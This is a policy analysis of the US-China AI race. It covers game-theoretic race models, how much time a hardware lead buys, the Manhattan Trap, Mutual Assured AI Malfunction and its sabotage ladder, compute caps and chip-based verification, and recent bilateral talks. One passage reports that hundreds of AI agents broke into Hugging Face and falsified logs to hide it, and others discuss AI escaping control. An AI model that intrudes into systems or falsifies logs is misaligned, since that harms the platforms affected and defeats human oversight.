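Less enmity always reduces the risk, because losing to a rival matters less. More teams usually increase it, because the leader is then likely to have a rival close behind. An exception arises when teams know only their own capability, because then only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. With µ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is then 4.0% with five teams and 4.7% with two.

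In this model, knowing where rivals stand makes things worse because a team that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions. Newer models suggest the opposite. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes work by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose their speed over time, and hidden capabilities make a slow pace harder to sustain. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a firm that keeps its best AI models private can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, so it gains more by breaking a slowdown.

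The models disagree because they give the players different options. The teams in the 2013 model choose once and cannot make agreements, so knowing about a rival only frightens them. In the newer models, restraint depends on each side noticing when the other speeds up. The United States and China watch each other over many years, so the newer result probably fits them better.

### Where states differ from the teams

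States can change their rivals' capability as well as their own. Export controls are meant to lower China's c, and stealing an AI model raises the thief's. The race model also assumes that nobody considers a rival's victory worse than a disaster. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials might consider it worse, as in the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

Another simplification in the paper is that the race has a single finish line. AI companies release new models every few months, and a country that loses one round can compete in the next. The paper also leaves out the possibility that teams attack one another or inspect one another's work.

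The most important difference for a hardware lead is that the United States has several competing teams. In the model, the leader's safety depends on its margin over the runner-up, and both may be American. OpenAI's lead over DeepSeek gives it little room for caution if Anthropic or Google is a month behind. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the contest between the United States and China as one between two identical players, but acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may also be in the race. Export controls can widen the gap between the countries, but only domestic rules or an agreement between the companies would stop American laboratories from racing one another.

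### How much time a hardware lead buys

A leader that pauses doesn't lose its lead as fast as one might expect. In Gan's model, the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning ideas that reach it from the leader. Diffusion is fast when the gap is wide and fades as the gap closes, because there is less left to learn. If u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops, then

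catch-up time / original lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

If u is 3.9, the ratio is 2, so a follower six months behind needs a year to catch up with a leader that has stopped. Gan takes both the six-month lead and the one-year catch-up time from an AI Futures Project scenario and calls the numbers illustrative. The six-month lead is close to the measured lag of Chinese models, but nobody has measured u.

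How long the leader can pause depends heavily on the follower's hardware. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. The same lead in models gives the leader almost three times as long to pause when the follower is short of chips. The leader could also slow down without stopping. In Gan's scenario, it normally uses half its compute for research on new capabilities, but it could cut this to about 0.9% without the follower ever overtaking it, though the gap would shrink. At 0.5%, with a quarter of its compute going to safety research, the leader would lose its lead after about 20 months.

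A year's pause by the leader alone cuts the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29% in this scenario. However, this result depends on the assumption that the danger ends for both countries once either reaches the final level of capability. Some other restrictions on the leader increase the total risk in the model because they slow the leader down late in the process, when the follower can catch up and both have very dangerous systems.

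A hardware lead is also worth less if progress is unpredictable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives the leader's chance of winning, when neither side hurries, as

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ / σ))

where σ measures uncertainty about the technology. A lead of 1 gives an 88% chance if σ is 0.5, but only 62% if σ is 2. If an unexpected idea could decide the contest, even a leader with many more chips may not feel safe enough to slow down.

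### Leads that expire

A leader that expects to lose its advantage has a reason to use it now. Suppose that in the 2013 model enmity is 0.5, and the leader is ahead by 0.4 today but will be ahead by only 0.1 next year. Finishing now carries a 20% chance of disaster, and waiting carries an 80% chance. Waiting would be worthwhile only if a year of safety research greatly reduced the danger.

During a joint pause, the lead becomes less secure as both countries' stocks of chips grow, even if the gap between their models stays the same. In Gan's scenario, a follower that resumed after a one-year pause would need 8.6 months to catch up, while one that resumed after a two-year pause would need 5.7 months.

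Forecasts of chip production give Washington little reason to hurry before 2030, though its lead looks less certain after that. But leaders act on what they believe, and an announcement can change their beliefs well before chip production changes. Huawei's promise of 1.4nm-class chips by 2031 might persuade an American official that time is running out, even though the planned chips would use much older transistors.

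A follower that expects to lose access to foreign technology has a reason to act before that happens. One peaceful response is to stockpile, as Chinese buyers did with foreign memory before the American ban took full effect. Companies that rent chips abroad now have the same reason to finish their training runs before the new licensing rule stops them, and to copy American models while they still have access.

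The danger of war is much greater if the follower expects to be permanently weaker militarily. Rendall and colleagues note that states have gone to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. The obvious modern equivalent would be an attack on data centres, and the follower would have reason to launch one only while it could still succeed. A leader that wants to avoid an attack has to make its lead look both durable and harmless, but measures that make the lead durable, such as a wider chip ban, also make it look more threatening.

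### A ceiling for both

A physical limit on chips would end this kind of reasoning only if it also kept both countries from reaching the AI they fear. In that case, neither would gain much by hurrying, and both could plan for a stable balance.

If dangerous AI were possible below the limit, the leader would stop while the follower kept growing, and the two would end up closely matched. In the 2013 model, a lead of zero means no precautions. Hatz reports that close rivals are also especially dangerous in a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues. In that model, investing in safety can increase the risk if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

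With equal hardware, rivals would compete on algorithms and finished models, which can be kept secret but also stolen. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if a well-resourced state can steal the parameters of the best model, nobody is likely to get far ahead. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, and Toby Ord, whose study Hatz summarises, concludes from this that even security as tight as at Los Alamos would leave rival AI teams close behind. Katzke and Futerman point out in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that tighter security also has drawbacks, since isolated computers and constant surveillance could put off the best researchers, and putting everything in one place makes it easier to attack.

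For now, a Chinese thief would still be short of chips to run a stolen model, and physical limits are unlikely to change that before the mid-2030s.

### The case for racing

Supporters of a race think superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work) would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that those who have it "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". Superintelligence might make nuclear retaliation impossible by finding an enemy's submarines and missile launchers, or by running a missile defence that nothing could get through. If this is right, a country that came second could lose its independence.

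Aschenbrenner also argues that a country with a "healthy lead" can give up part of it to work on controlling its AI, and can then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Both the 2013 model and Gan's support the first claim, provided that the lead is large and the leader actually uses it to be more cautious.

Katzke and Futerman, who oppose racing, give an example of how a cautious government could still choose to race. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, an outcome it considers just as bad as losing control. Racing is then the lesser risk. To change that, the United States would have to reduce the 20% to below 10%, through an agreement it can check or by making it harder for China to build the system.

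*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It measures a country's security as

security = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

where ψ is positive and measures the rivalry. Pausing then always looks bad if the rival continues. But this follows partly from the formula, which contains no term for a disaster that destroys both countries.

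### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumption that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, and argue that this makes racing self-defeating. A rival that shares the assumption will see the American project as a threat to its survival. If the rival can steal the results, the United States gains little by racing. If it can't, it has a reason to attack before the project is finished. Hiding the project is unlikely to work, because its electricity use, buildings and supply chains would reveal it.

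They add that loss of control becomes worse and more likely under this assumption. An AI that could defeat the world's armies would be catastrophic if it escaped control. It would also have to improve extremely quickly to get so far ahead, leaving little time to test it. Even if the project succeeded, the few people in charge of the AI would have enormous power over their own country, which would endanger the democracy the project was meant to defend.

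They therefore see the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does and races only if it expects the other to race. The table compares their payoffs with those in Gan's main example. The two papers use different scales, so only the order within each column matters.

| What a country does | Katzke and Futerman | Gan |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back together with its rival | 10 | 2.5 |
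| Races alone | 2 | 3.2 |
| Races against its rival | 1 | 1.0 |
| Holds back alone | 0 | 0.6 |

A country should hold back under Katzke and Futerman's payoffs if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will also hold back. Under Gan's payoffs, it should race regardless of what it expects its rival to do, unless monitoring changes those payoffs.

The main difference is the value of racing alone. Gan assumes a 20% chance of catastrophe when one country races. If that chance were above 34%, all else equal, holding back together would be worth more than racing alone, and Gan's example would become a trust dilemma too. So the two sides disagree largely about how dangerous it is to win. Nobody has good evidence for either figure, and Gan says there is nothing to guide the choice of values for survival and control in the example.

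Supporters of racing can reply that the two countries don't trust each other, and that a government can't stake its survival on a payoff table. They can also question the threat of war. Rendall and colleagues, though they oppose racing, find it hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another over what looks like harmless research. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not destroy the programme. The risk would rise sharply if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, and a crisis over Taiwan could turn into a war for several reasons at once.

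The Manhattan Trap also applies only to a race for a sudden, decisive advantage. A large stock of chips builds up openly over years and helps the economy and the armed forces gradually. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. A hardware lead is therefore easier to justify than a crash programme, as long as the rival can tell the two apart.

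### Would the lead be worth the risk?

Several critics argue that winning the race is worth less than the racers think. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention diminishing returns from adding more compute, and the view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of weapons such as drones. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that countries give up lasting safeguards for leads that disappear within months. Abiri's evidence is that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. That figure probably comes from the same kind of user ratings as Stanford's 2.7%, so it is weak evidence of the gap on hard problems. The argument also applies better to models than to hardware, since copying TSMC's factories takes many years, compared with months for a model.

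Rendall and colleagues dispute Aschenbrenner's case for a healthy lead. They argue that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home as well as deter one abroad, and that China might not wait for the United States to finish building it. They also doubt that Washington would use its lead to work on safety, because the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want. Aschenbrenner's best answer is that a narrow lead would leave even less room for caution. That is true in the models, but a larger lead helps only if the government that has it wants to be careful.

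### Are both governments racing?

American leaders talk as if they are in a race. *Please don't win the AI race*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes President Trump saying that "America is going to win it". In September 2026 he wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Vice President Vance told the 2025 AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and OpenAI warned the government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". OpenAI gains from light regulation and public support for data centres, so its warning is weak evidence of what Beijing intends.

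Washington's actions are less consistent. American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, but this is mostly private money invested for profit. The Manhattan-style programme is still a proposal. Rendall and colleagues also cite the repeated loosening of chip controls, including the approval of H200 sales, as a sign that Washington is not consistently racing. In November 2026, a month after their paper, the government tightened the controls again by restricting rented compute.

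They doubt even more that China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says that "US-associated actors" have promoted almost all of the racing story. Beijing's refusal of most H200s supports their view, since a government that wanted superintelligence as soon as possible would probably have accepted the best chips on offer. China's leading companies also publish many of their models and methods, which would be odd if the country were racing in secret.

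Chinese spending is harder to interpret. The hundreds of billions of dollars planned for chips and data centres could pay for a race, but they also fit an effort to stop relying on American suppliers and spread AI through the economy. China has hidden some of its fastest supercomputers, so the lack of a visible project doesn't prove that none exists. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite a 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

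Public evidence suggests that China is competing hard in chips and AI but not sacrificing its other goals to reach superintelligence first. That could change if Beijing came to believe American speeches about a race to superintelligence. A Chinese crash programme would then seem to confirm the fears behind those speeches, even if the speeches had helped to cause it.

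## Sabotage, deterrence and agreed limits

A government that fears a rival's AI project can race against it, sabotage it, threaten to sabotage it, or negotiate limits that bind both sides.

### Why large machines are easy targets

Very few machines are big enough to matter in a race. Colossus 2 has about 4% of the AI computing power in the United States, if the country has the equivalent of 27 million H100s. Its owner cannot move it or hide it. A site of that size uses hundreds of megawatts and gives off the same amount of heat through outdoor cooling equipment, which is visible in satellite photographs. Cottier and Bye used such photographs to study Huawei's Horinger campus. If the power or the cooling fails, the chips stop. Repairs may have to wait for transformers, which are already scarce, and new chips come from TSMC and a few memory makers.

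*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that putting the machine underground would not help much. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They estimate that an underground data centre takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that the whole project would cost several hundred billion dollars. The site would be hard to cool and later expand, and a rival would have several more years to recruit an insider or interfere with the construction.

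### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and his co-authors think this exposure could restrain rival states. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stalemate in which either superpower would have brought about its own destruction by launching a nuclear attack.

Suppose one state is close to building a superintelligence. If it loses control of the system, every other state is in danger. If it keeps control, it might be able to neutralise their nuclear weapons and dictate terms to them. Both possibilities give its rivals a reason to stop the project before it succeeds.

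The trigger for an attack is therefore a bid for what the paper calls a "strategic monopoly". The most likely route to one is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. The paper describes 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if they made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take one year, and a rival that waited for proof before attacking could easily be too late.

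The paper arranges the possible responses as a ladder:

| Step | What a rival might do |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spy on the developer's staff, messages and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Steal the model or quietly make its training go badly |
| Open cyberattack | Disable a data centre or its power supply |
| Physical attack | Strike data centres or power plants |
| Wider hostilities | Attack many data centres or threaten targets unrelated to AI |

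The authors think the first three steps should usually be enough. Their precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that secretly damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.

A government that expects sabotage has less reason to start such a project. Let s be the chance that a rival notices the project and disables it in time. The prize is what the government gains if it succeeds, and the cost is what it loses if it fails. The threat deters the government if

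s > prize / (prize + cost)

If the prize is worth four times the cost, s has to be above 80%. A rival with a 90% chance of noticing the project and an 80% chance of then disabling it has only a 72% chance of stopping it. Two such rivals acting independently have a 92% chance, which supports the paper's point that any one worried rival can stop the project. But more rivals also make mistakes more likely. If each of the two has a 10% chance of attacking a harmless project, there is a 19% chance that at least one will.

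Hendrycks and colleagues say MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, without any treaty. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, because a country that felt safe from retaliation might strike first. To keep MAIM stable, the paper recommends a similar understanding that nobody will fortify their data centres. It also recommends building them far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

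### Would the threat work?

Nuclear deterrence had a clear trigger, because nobody could mistake a nuclear attack for anything else. A MAIM attack has to come before any harm is visible, so the attacker has to guess what a project will become.

Rivals may not be able to make that guess accurately. Hatz reports that critics of comparing AI to nuclear weapons stress how hard AI is to detect. Satellites can find a large cluster but cannot show what it is computing, and a better algorithm leaves no trace outside the building. CSIS thinks the United States might learn of a major Chinese advance one to two years late. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spying on most AI companies is easy, since one undisclosed flaw in common office or phone software is enough. This is less likely to be true of a secret national project. Hendrycks and colleagues also want companies to protect their models better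 against theft by terrorists, which would make spying harder for governments too.

It is also unclear how far a project can go before it provokes an attack. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the first stages of self-improvement may already be under way, because AI coding agents do so much of the engineering at AI companies. Automation could increase gradually, with no obvious point at which a rival should act. The ladder shows how an attacker could escalate but not how much automation would justify each step. Hendrycks and colleagues count this among the "wicked problems" that no technical fix can settle. They propose that each side make its readiness to attack well known and use the threat to demand inspections that distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre running a chatbot.

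Large training runs fail every few hours even without interference, so covert sabotage can be hard to recognize. A government that mistakes it for bad luck has no reason to give up its project. A government could also mistake an ordinary fault for an attack and retaliate. Rendall and colleagues add that a state could enter a crisis without knowing that a rival had already broken into its systems.

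A state can also reduce its exposure by spreading its computing over many places. If an attack destroyed Colossus 2, the United States would still have 96% of its AI computing power. Engineers with a saved copy of the model could continue elsewhere or train across several sites. With effective compute growing 13-fold a year, an attacker would have to destroy 92% of it to set the country back a year. This assumes that growth resumes immediately, which is optimistic while chip factories are full. Still, one successful attack would cause only a short delay, so the threat would have to include repeated attacks on a project's staff, software and training runs. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a rival could also threaten targets unrelated to AI, which would work however widely the chips were spread. Such threats would bring the two states closer to an ordinary war.

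The last steps of the ladder involve attacking a nuclear power. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before China had a bomb, and decided against it. The ladder's proponents hope that a well-understood ladder and better cyberweapons would keep a conflict below that level. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. A government that agreed with him would have much less reason to attack. But Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to use force in a crisis.

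MAIM is therefore more convincing as a forecast of spying and covert interference than as a description of a stable balance. Those methods might slow a project, but a government that thought its survival was at stake would probably keep going.

### Taiwan

A state could also attack the chip supply. Hendrycks and colleagues include chip factories among the possible targets of covert sabotage. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, and most of its factories are in Taiwan. Because China claims the island, a war could stop production there even if AI was not the cause.

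| | Would lose | Would keep |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Most new AI chips | Existing clusters and some production in Arizona |
| China | New smuggled and rented chips, Taiwanese chips for its electronics industry, and probably foreign parts for its own factories | Existing clusters and SMIC's output, as long as its machines run |
| Taiwan | Its most important industry | Little that could replace it |

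The United States would lose more in AI because it would no longer get its share of Nvidia's growing output. China has about 3.6 million at home, and its factories might add another million in the first year. If the American total stayed at 27 million and Chinese factories' output then grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, China would catch up in just under four years. If their output grew by a factor of 1.5 instead, it would take more than six.

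This could tempt Beijing, and American export controls add to the temptation, because China would have more to lose from a halt in TSMC's production if it bought millions of chips from the company. But a war would do China enormous harm by disrupting its sea trade and probably bringing severe sanctions. Capturing the factories would not solve China's chip problem either, since the factories need foreign spare parts, materials and engineers. The chip gap alone is therefore a poor reason to invade, though it might influence a government that was already considering an invasion.

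An attack on TSMC would also come too late to stop an American project that already had its chips. It would make more sense if Beijing expected the contest to last many years.

Dependence on TSMC gives the United States a strong reason to protect Taiwan. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends making more AI chips in the United States, so that a crisis in Taiwan would do less damage. This would reduce what China could gain by stopping TSMC's factories on the island, but it would also weaken one of America's reasons to defend Taiwan.

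The two governments discuss Taiwan mainly as a question of sovereignty. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that when the two leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Xi Jinping urged the American side to "do the right thing" on Taiwan. Trump reportedly said that the United States does not support the island's independence. Global Times is Chinese state media and has an interest in emphasising that remark.

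### What a cap on compute would count

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a voluntary halt to AI development to fail, because armed forces want the same dangerous abilities that would trigger the halt, and neither side could check that the other had stopped. A cap on compute could be easier to check, since inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure what a model can do.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to cap compute, by limiting either the total FLOP in a training run or the speed of a cluster in FLOP/s. It gives 10^25 FLOP and 10^20 FLOP/s as examples of thresholds that would trigger closer scrutiny. One co-author works for PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI.

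These two thresholds are far apart in practice. Reaching 10^20 FLOP/s takes about 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, they would complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in three days and could do 35 times as much computation in 100 days. To make a run of 10^25 FLOP impossible within 100 days, the cap would have to limit clusters to about 2,900 H100s.

Which country gives up more also depends on the cap chosen. A limit of 100,000 H100s per cluster would mainly affect the United States, since Colossus 2 is 11 times that size, while Horinger, at an estimated 81,000, is within the limit. Freezing each country's total compute at its present level would preserve the American lead.

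The second kind of proposal has failed before. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

A fixed cap also becomes less strict as algorithms improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore suggest that a panel of experts regularly lower it, using broad tests to measure how much less compute a given level of performance needs. Uranium is easier to regulate in this respect because the amount needed for a bomb doesn't shrink every year.

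The rules would also have to define a training run. A developer could train a model in several stages, or use separate clusters to generate practice attempts for reinforcement learning. If the cap covered only the last stage on the main cluster, most of the compute could end up not counting toward it.

### How to check a cap

Some of the tools for checking a cap already exist, but the ones that could enforce it do not.

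| Method | Status in late 2026 | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| International chip register | Proposed; companies have their own sales records | Smuggled chips and older chips with poor records |
| Power and heat seen from outside | Researchers already use satellite photographs | Small or disguised clusters, and what the chips compute |
| Inspections of AI sites | Proposed; routine for nuclear materials | Sites that nobody declares |
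| Location tracking | Deployed by Nvidia | Who is using a chip, and for what |
| Encrypted computing on AI chips | On sale | Physical tampering by the chip's owner |
| Tamper-proof limits on use | Design only | Chips made without them |

High caps would be much easier to check than low ones. A run of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days takes about 290,000 H100s and 430 megawatts. A country doing this secretly with smuggled chips would have to gather in one place nearly half of the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. A run of 10^25 FLOP in the same time would take only 2,900 H100s and about 4 megawatts, so the site could pass for an ordinary factory. The smuggled chips would be enough for more than 200 such clusters.

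Outside observation is also imprecise. The estimate for Horinger ranges from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so satellite photographs could not show whether it exceeded a limit of 100,000. On-site inspectors could count the chips and check how they are connected.

A government might refuse inspections because inspectors could learn its secrets. Hatz describes a study by Ding of American cooperation on nuclear safety with Russia and China, which found that sharing complex technologies required a lot of trust for the same reason. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest letting an AI system inspect the code and report only whether the site was following the rules, though they call this speculative. Both sides would also have to trust the AI inspector.

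Functions built into the chips could avoid some of these problems. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second, "guarantee" processor. This processor sits between the chip and the outside world, where it can record what the chip does, and signs its reports with a secret key. Combined reports from many chips could prove that a training run stayed below a computing limit without revealing the exact amount used or the model's design. If someone opened the case, the device would erase its key and could also disable the chip permanently.

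The same device could enforce rules. For example, the chip could stop working unless it received an update every three months, and any change to its rules could require approval from several governments. To trust the device, those governments would need to be able to inspect its design and monitor how it was made.

Petrie and colleagues, who wrote their proposal for the British research funding agency ARIA, are confident that some version of it would work but expect the first versions to be less secure. They name encrypted computing as a starting point. When they wrote in April 2025, Nvidia's version of encrypted computing could not yet protect jobs that used several chips, though the company had suggested that its next generation would.

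Adding such devices to new chips would leave the old ones uncontrolled. If the world's stock of AI compute grows 2.5-fold a year, today's chips will make up only 16% of it in two years. But the American chips among them would still equal about 25 machines the size of Colossus 2, so a treaty would need to cover them through registration and inspection.

Nuclear arms control is a useful precedent for compute caps because both technologies depend on scarce materials and large facilities. However, governments would have to allow millions of AI chips in ordinary use, such as in shops and hospitals, whereas enriched uranium has far fewer ordinary users. Political attitudes may also have to change before countries can agree on caps. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the bomb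 from spreading. They see no similar shared view of AI yet.

### Calls for a slower pace

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. An open letter from employees, *Pacing the Frontier*, also appealed for a more measured pace. Evaluators can report that a model is dangerous, but they don't limit how much compute its successor gets. The other two steps would depend on rivals acting together.

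Trump rejected the idea. Rendall and colleagues cite a New York Times report, published two days after Amodei's essay, in which Trump said AI needed only a smart president to rein it in. Later that month he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes".

Wang, who co-wrote MAIM, has since joined those asking for a change of course. In a November essay, Wang wrote that AI researchers would have to depart from the "default path" for people to stay in control, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.

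### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry (quoted in Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Just before his summit with Xi in Washington that month, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). At the summit, the two governments nevertheless agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents.

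The White House announcement gave no starting date for the channel. It also did not specify which incidents would count or what information the United States and China would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek news report.

A channel like this could prevent one of the mistakes that make MAIM dangerous. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and broke into a Chinese network, it might look like a deliberate attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo considers such a break-in a likely reason to use the channel. Nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models had already broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to hide it. Triolo points out that both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents.

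The closest Cold War parallel is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. It helped them communicate but did not limit their weapons. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, told a panel that September's modest results may be close to the most that US-China relations now allow.

In early November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US-China AI dialogue would also cover how to test advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Less than a week later, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to rented computing power, and Beijing objected.

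At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026)). The next day, he announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails", but gave no details (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). The two statements are compatible if he accepts a deal between two countries but not a global regulator.

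Bessent gave one specific example, saying the leaders had agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without a human involved. VOA notes that this promise appears in no written statement from the talks, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how it would work. The promise would be even harder to verify than a compute cap, because satellite images cannot show whether a person approved an order. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council also warns that commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the AI recommends.

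None of these agreements limits chips, clusters or training runs. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where tariffs are the main unresolved issue, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent told the same interviewer that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.
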